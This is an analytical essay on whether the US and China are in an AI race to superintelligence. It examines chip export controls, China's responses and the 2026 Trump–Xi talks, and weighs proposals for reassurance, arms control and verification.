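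Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI did business with both AI developers and the American military.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is a reason to distrust American claims about Chinese intentions, but it doesn't establish what those intentions are. People with money at stake can still be right. British arms makers, for example, stood to profit from the naval scare of 1909, but the reports that German shipyards had received early orders were accurate.

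Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, takes the opposite view, describing a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers that only money and physical limits hold back. The dispute is partly about what "race" means. The two countries are clearly in a race if the word means fierce competition with few rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies a narrower claim, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, so both views could be right.

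Rendall and colleagues worry that if the story of a race took hold, China might feel compelled to race, making the story true. So far, Beijing has mostly answered American talk of dominance with criticism and diplomacy, which is soft balancing at most. In 2026, it helped set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which the *Qiushi* essay presents as a response to appeals from developing countries.

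### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met twice in autumn 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

China's state news agency, Xinhua, published the official Chinese account of Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xiong, 2026). In it, only Trump uses the new term, when he asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xi still refers to artificial intelligence, and asks both countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control. So even if Xi accepted the American term, that is not evidence that China has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

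American officials described more agreement than Xinhua did. Trump said the next day that the two countries would do "some joint guardrails". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would go much further than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account mentions neither the guardrails nor the military promise. It is short, so the omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, but the public evidence for the promise comes only from the American side.

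The two presidents did not settle their main dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no resolution on AI chips or export controls. Trump also said that day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Governments can race and negotiate at the same time, as the Americans and Soviets did for decades, so the talks are weak evidence either way, and Beijing's decisions about chips are more informative.

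### How China responded to the chip controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China on 7 October 2022. China retaliated with export controls on materials. In August 2023, it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In October 2025, it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. These controls gave China bargaining power but did not speed up Chinese AI.

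Beijing also spent more on its own chip industry, mainly through a series of national investment funds:

| Fund | Year | Size in billions of yuan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 |
| Second | 2019 | 204 |
| Third | 2024 | 344 |

China's third chip fund, the only one since the 2022 controls, is about as large as the first two combined, but only about 15% above the trend they set. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the same growth would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. Two funds make a very rough trend, and the second may itself have been partly a reaction to earlier US restrictions on sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Still, China was clearly paying for its own chip industry years before it lost access to the best American AI chips.

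The controls may have changed how Chinese companies behaved more than how much the state spent. A podcast speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* argues that the threat of a cut-off brought the Chinese chip industry together and made it advance much faster. That is plausible, since Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips until they could no longer buy Nvidia's and had no other supplier.

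### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

The loosening of the controls is a better test of China's motives than the controls themselves. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200, though not Nvidia's newest chip, was far better than anything the company had recently been allowed to sell in China.

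Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked H200s in January 2026, and Beijing then approved some purchases case by case. In 2025, it had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Beijing seems to have been willing to give up some computing power in the short run to protect the market for Chinese chips. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have wanted as many H200s as it could get.

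There are other possible explanations. Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies depended on it, and Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20. But Stalin used uranium from wherever his teams could find it, and neither concern would have stopped a government that thought it was in his position in August 1945.

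Rendall and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Washington, because a government determined to win a race to superintelligence would not repeatedly loosen its controls on the chips its rival needs. Beijing's reactions are also harder to interpret because American policy kept changing before Chinese policy had time to adjust.

The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026, the day Trump set off for China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a new rule meant to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences to obtain such chips, though systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The rule also formally repealed a Biden-era licensing system that the Commerce Department had announced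 in early 2025 it would not enforce. Between that announcement and the new rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) relays reports that China was expanding distillation to get around the chip restrictions. Copying models this way speeds up Chinese AI development, so it is closer to counter-racing than a ban on gallium exports is. But if the reports are right, the immediate reason was the loss of chips.

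### The lead, the controls, business or older plans?

Most of China's actions have more than one plausible cause.

| Chinese action | Most likely causes |
|---|---|
| First chip fund, 2014 | Older plans for self-reliance |
| National AI plan, 2017 | Older plans; foreign progress in AI |
| Chatbots after ChatGPT, 2023 | Business; the American lead |
| Limits on metal exports, 2023–25 | American export controls and trade disputes |
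| Third chip fund, 2024 | Older plans; American export controls |
| Strong open-weight models, 2025–26 | Business; the chip shortage |

The 2017 plan may be the best example of a reaction to the lead itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. China's government published its plan two months later. It must have started drafting the plan before Ke lost, but the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called these matches China's "Sputnik moment". The plan can't have been a reaction to the countrywide US controls on AI chips, which came later.

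The causes are much harder to separate after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, 54 days after the new chip controls. Baidu introduced its own chatbot in March 2023, and dozens of other Chinese companies followed. By then they already knew that American models were ahead and that American chips would be scarce, so timing alone can't show which mattered more.

Commercial motives explain much of what Chinese AI companies did. ChatGPT showed that people wanted such a product, and Chinese companies would probably have copied it wherever it came from. Moonshot also competes with DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, so it would have a reason to release models quickly even if American progress stopped. Zhou notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one evaluation in July, but either ordinary competition or a secret state order could produce a result like that.

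The American lead still affects China commercially, because Chinese companies learn what is possible from American models and have to match them. This is counter-racing in a weak sense, since China would probably have been slower without American models to follow. It differs from the Soviet response to Hiroshima because Chinese companies are mostly seeking customers, and there is little public evidence that they are driven by fear of domination. China's nuclear build-up is poor evidence of that fear because it was under way before ChatGPT.

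### What outsiders can't know

Stalin's order setting up the atomic committee was secret. If Xi had given a similar order in October 2026, the public evidence in December might look much the same as it does now, because a new chip factory takes years to build and a government could move existing chips to a military laboratory without announcing it.

The lack of visible evidence should still count for something. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that China has a secret superintelligence project, and thinks such a project would have a 50% chance of leaving public traces by now. If there are no traces, the chance falls to

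(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the project were only a few weeks old and had a 10% chance of leaving traces, finding none would lower the chance that it exists only to about 18%. Public evidence is therefore much better at ruling out a large programme that has run for years than one that began last month.

Official statements have a similar weakness. The *Qiushi* essay is aimed at foreign governments as well as party members, and Xinhua publishes only what Beijing wants to confirm. Even complete access to Chinese archives would not show what China would have done if the United States had been less advanced.

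Actions that required China to sacrifice something would be more convincing evidence that it is racing. If Beijing started accepting every Nvidia chip it could get, even if this hurt Huawei, and DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing their best models, it would be much harder to explain China's behaviour by business interests and a desire for self-reliance.

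## Can a leader calm its rivals and still stay ahead?

A leader that wants to stay ahead without provoking a crash programme or an attack has to convince its rival that it won't abuse its advantage. A promise alone won't do, because the leader could break it later (Fearon's commitment problem), so the rival will look for something that would still restrain the leader then. The reassurance also has to work quickly, since the American lead was only about three months in December 2026 by Raschka's measure.

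### Deny chips now, share benefits later

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another, coordinate safety rules and spread AI's economic benefits. The coalition would later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

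Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, the use of overseas data centres and distillation. The paper also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

China is supposed to accept because joining would bring large benefits and staying out would leave it much worse off. In his 2024 essay, Amodei called military superiority "the stick" and shared benefits "the carrot". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a further step, in which democracies would use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help to democratise them. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that accepting would mean giving up their AI programme and then losing power. In his 2026 essay, Amodei says members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but would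 have to reject AI-powered repression. He also compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, which is unlikely to reassure the country the plan would hold back.

Even friendly governments deciding whether to depend on American AI might doubt the promise to share, because the US could suddenly cut off their access. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

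The Fudan authors think Anthropic backs the coalition to align itself with American strategy and win friendlier treatment from the Trump administration, even though this conflicts with its need for customers around the world. They also point out that Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but not against other countries, which is the use that matters to Beijing.

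Allies could make the plan more believable if they had some control over the leader. Karl Mueller suggests in RAND's 2025 collection that even a multinational group without China might reassure Beijing if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain the United States. Under Amodei's plan, allies would get chips and protection, but he doesn't propose giving them a veto over how the United States uses its lead. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed coalition also can't inspect the countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing.

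The coalition could deny China chips quickly, because export controls already exist. But the bargain would come only after China had fallen further behind, so the plan delays easing China's fear of domination and probably makes it worse in the meantime.

### Spend part of the lead on safety

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead if its AI became hard to control. The leader might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. His plan doesn't depend on an early agreement with China.

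A six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to 18 months, but a leader only three months ahead would fall behind. Moving computing power to safety would shorten the lead by less. A company that gave half of its experimental computing power to safety, but kept the same labour working on capabilities, would slow its software progress by about 27%, according to the formula Tadepalli used. After a year, its lead would be roughly three months shorter.

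The delay might make an accident less likely, which would benefit China too. But if the delay succeeded, the United States would still be ahead and would have a more reliable superintelligence, so a rival that feared American power more than an accident would feel no safer.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that understood the dangers of superintelligence would also see what it could gain, and would be too tempted to break the agreement. He favors securing the lead first and then offering a bargain like the one over nuclear technology, in which countries accepted limits on weapons in return for help with peaceful uses. Under his proposal, American military power would back the rules.

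The nuclear history doesn't fit this plan very well. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, in December 1953, four years after the first Soviet bomb. When the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, both already had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. We can learn little from this about whether a leader could impose terms on its main rival. Sharing nuclear technology also carried risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water.

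*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This objection seems right at least about reassurance, because he would offer China a deal only after it had lost most of its power to refuse.

### Promise not to attack

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, proposes the opposite of deterrence by sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, and keep the means to retaliate.

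Governments could make such a promise in one summit statement. But China would mainly fear what American AI could do once it was finished, and the promise would help the United States finish it. China would also gain something, because it could keep working on its own AI without the threat of sabotage. This might be enough if China expected to stay close behind. The plan therefore fits badly with chip controls, which are meant to keep China from staying close.

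Restraint is also hard to prove. If the United States learned to find Chinese missile launchers in its satellite data and chose not to use that ability, China would see no sign of that restraint. Revealing the method might earn some trust, but it would also frighten China and help it hide the launchers.

Mazarr admits that promises alone can't overcome the distrust between the two countries. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that neither side faces a sudden defeat. He accepts that the calculation could change if one side did approach such a threshold.

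Mueller discusses ways to reassure a rival that require greater sacrifices, including joint development by American and Chinese companies and deliberately leaving American AI open to attack. Joint development might reduce suspicion but would also give China more capability. Leaving American AI open to attack would be hard to arrange because it is spread across many sites and several private companies. Mueller also warns that a country's reputation changes slowly. Racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure rivals, but a leader that held back might not look much less threatening.

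### Make second place survivable

In the AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The United States would not try to win the race or slow it. It would have good reasons to take these steps whatever China did, so the strategy doesn't depend on trust.

China could do the same, and has already begun to with its nuclear forces by building new silos and mobile missiles. If each country knew it could survive the other's lead, coming second would be harmful but not fatal. This plan comes closest to removing the fear of domination, whereas Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's plans mostly postpone it.

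There might also be an economic reward. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that is slower to reach advanced AI could still gain more in the long run by managing accidents and misuse better. Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to them. The follower starts two years later, gains 80 and loses only 10. The follower then nets 70 a year against the leader's 60, and its total net gain overtakes the leader's 14 years after the leader started.

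The follower can wait fourteen years only if the leader can't use its advantage to end the contest sooner. Resilience makes an early end less likely but can't rule it out. If AI could disarm a nuclear power within months, a tougher electricity grid wouldn't help much.

Some countermeasures would also create a new security dilemma. A system that stops Chinese drones from attacking American bases might also stop the drones that guard Chinese missile launchers. Mueller expects companies to resist resilience measures that make them less efficient. Dispersing data centres or replacing vulnerable equipment could take years. The United States would have to do most of this work before it knew that an acceleration was coming.

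### Make military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, think governments can't control AI the way they control nuclear material. They say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so widespread. For example, software that plans supermarket deliveries can also plan an army's supplies.

One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that keeps military AI recognisable, rather than limiting AI itself. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips and separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can check. Members would apply the same rules to any country that wanted their military AI.

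Such choices have a precedent. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground, which let outsiders tell them apart. Both governments made these choices for practical reasons, not to help inspectors.

Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons, since governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from outsiders. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

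A state with something to hide would leave the watermark off its military systems, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe reply that rules adopted early make deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. That is a fair point about specialised equipment, but it is less convincing for a hacking model that runs on the same chips as a customer-service chatbot.

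The cartel also wouldn't stop a civilian laboratory from starting an intelligence explosion. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their scheme works only if AGI gives no state a massive first-mover advantage and secret leads are short. So it could calm a rivalry in which neither side expects domination, but it can't remove that expectation where it exists.

### What inspectors might learn

Agreements to limit AI need a way to detect cheating. The think tank NIPP (2026) expects China to sign rules that slow everyone else and then ignore them, because China is behind and would gain by speeding up. China could just as easily suspect the leader of cheating.

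In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspections often can't solve this problem because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one state may weaken the other by exposing its secrets. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

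A simple calculation shows how this can make a deal impossible. Let m be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss from getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if mL is at least (1 − m)G. Now let B be the value of the agreement to the inspected state, and S the damage if inspectors learned everything. If the damage grows in step with m, the state accepts inspections only while mS is no more than B. Both conditions hold when

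G / (G + L) ≤ m ≤ B / S

In the table, L is 5 and B is 3.

| Case | G | S | Monitoring needed | Most the state accepts | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize, modest secrets | 10 | 4 | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Modest prize, valuable secrets | 10 | 6 | 67% | 50% | No |
| Decisive prize, modest secrets | 100 | 4 | 95% | 75% | No |

AI may offer a decisive advantage while also depending on valuable secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's military forces, but a full check on an AI model could reveal the algorithms and training data that make it better than its rivals. The leader has more of these secrets to lose, while the follower may worry more that inspectors will find weaknesses to attack.

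Sometimes governments can agree to limit only what they can observe from outside. During talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union saw inspections on its territory as spying and offered at most three a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

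Tracking chips might offer a similar way around the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a limit on the computing power used in training, enforced by tracking AI chips. Counting chips reveals less than reading a company's code, but inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. The agreement would also ban dangerous research, which is much harder to detect. If it worked, neither country would get a superintelligence it could use to dominate the other. The leader would have to give up its best chance of a decisive advantage, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist.

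### Could governments agree in time?

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that governments decide in advance how to recognise the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would announce when AI had reached that point. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention to draft treaties on AI and the technologies it might produce. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

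This would require fairly little of the leader. If China paused as well, the United States would keep its whole lead, and if China didn't, a three-month lead would shrink to two months. China would get to negotiate while it still had some leverage. But MacAskill expects the United States to make most of the final decisions, and it could ignore the treaties later if it became powerful enough. Unless the convention produced something that could still restrain the leader, it would only postpone domination by about a month. The panel's announcement might also set off the race it was meant to prevent, by revealing to every rival that the leader was close to a breakthrough.

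A month is also very short. Earlier agreements suggest how much depends on work done beforehand:

| Agreement | Earlier work | Final negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | Allied draft of 1944 | 2 months |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Nearly 5 years of talks | 10 days |
| First US–Soviet strategic arms limits, 1972 | Proposals since 1967 | 30 months |
| Common rules on nuclear exports, 1978 | Supplier list of 1974 | Almost 3 years |

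Even a lead of 12 to 24 months would be too short for another negotiation like the one in 1969–72. A convention could succeed in a month only if governments arrived with treaties almost ready to sign and a way to check that everyone had paused. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's idea for a pause has a similar condition, that leading American and Chinese laboratories stop together under effective verification.

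Britain has started a slower diplomatic effort. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact would avoid the membership problem of Amodei's coalition. Its principles would also be easier to accept than limits on computing power, though Trump's opposition to robust regulation could weaken them.

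If the G20 adopted the Compact at the end of 2027, and METR's trend continued until then, AI could handle tasks about ten times as long as in late 2026. Disclosure and independent checks might give governments practice at inspecting AI before a stricter agreement required it. But human control wouldn't by itself reassure a follower, because a superintelligence that obeyed the American president could still threaten China.
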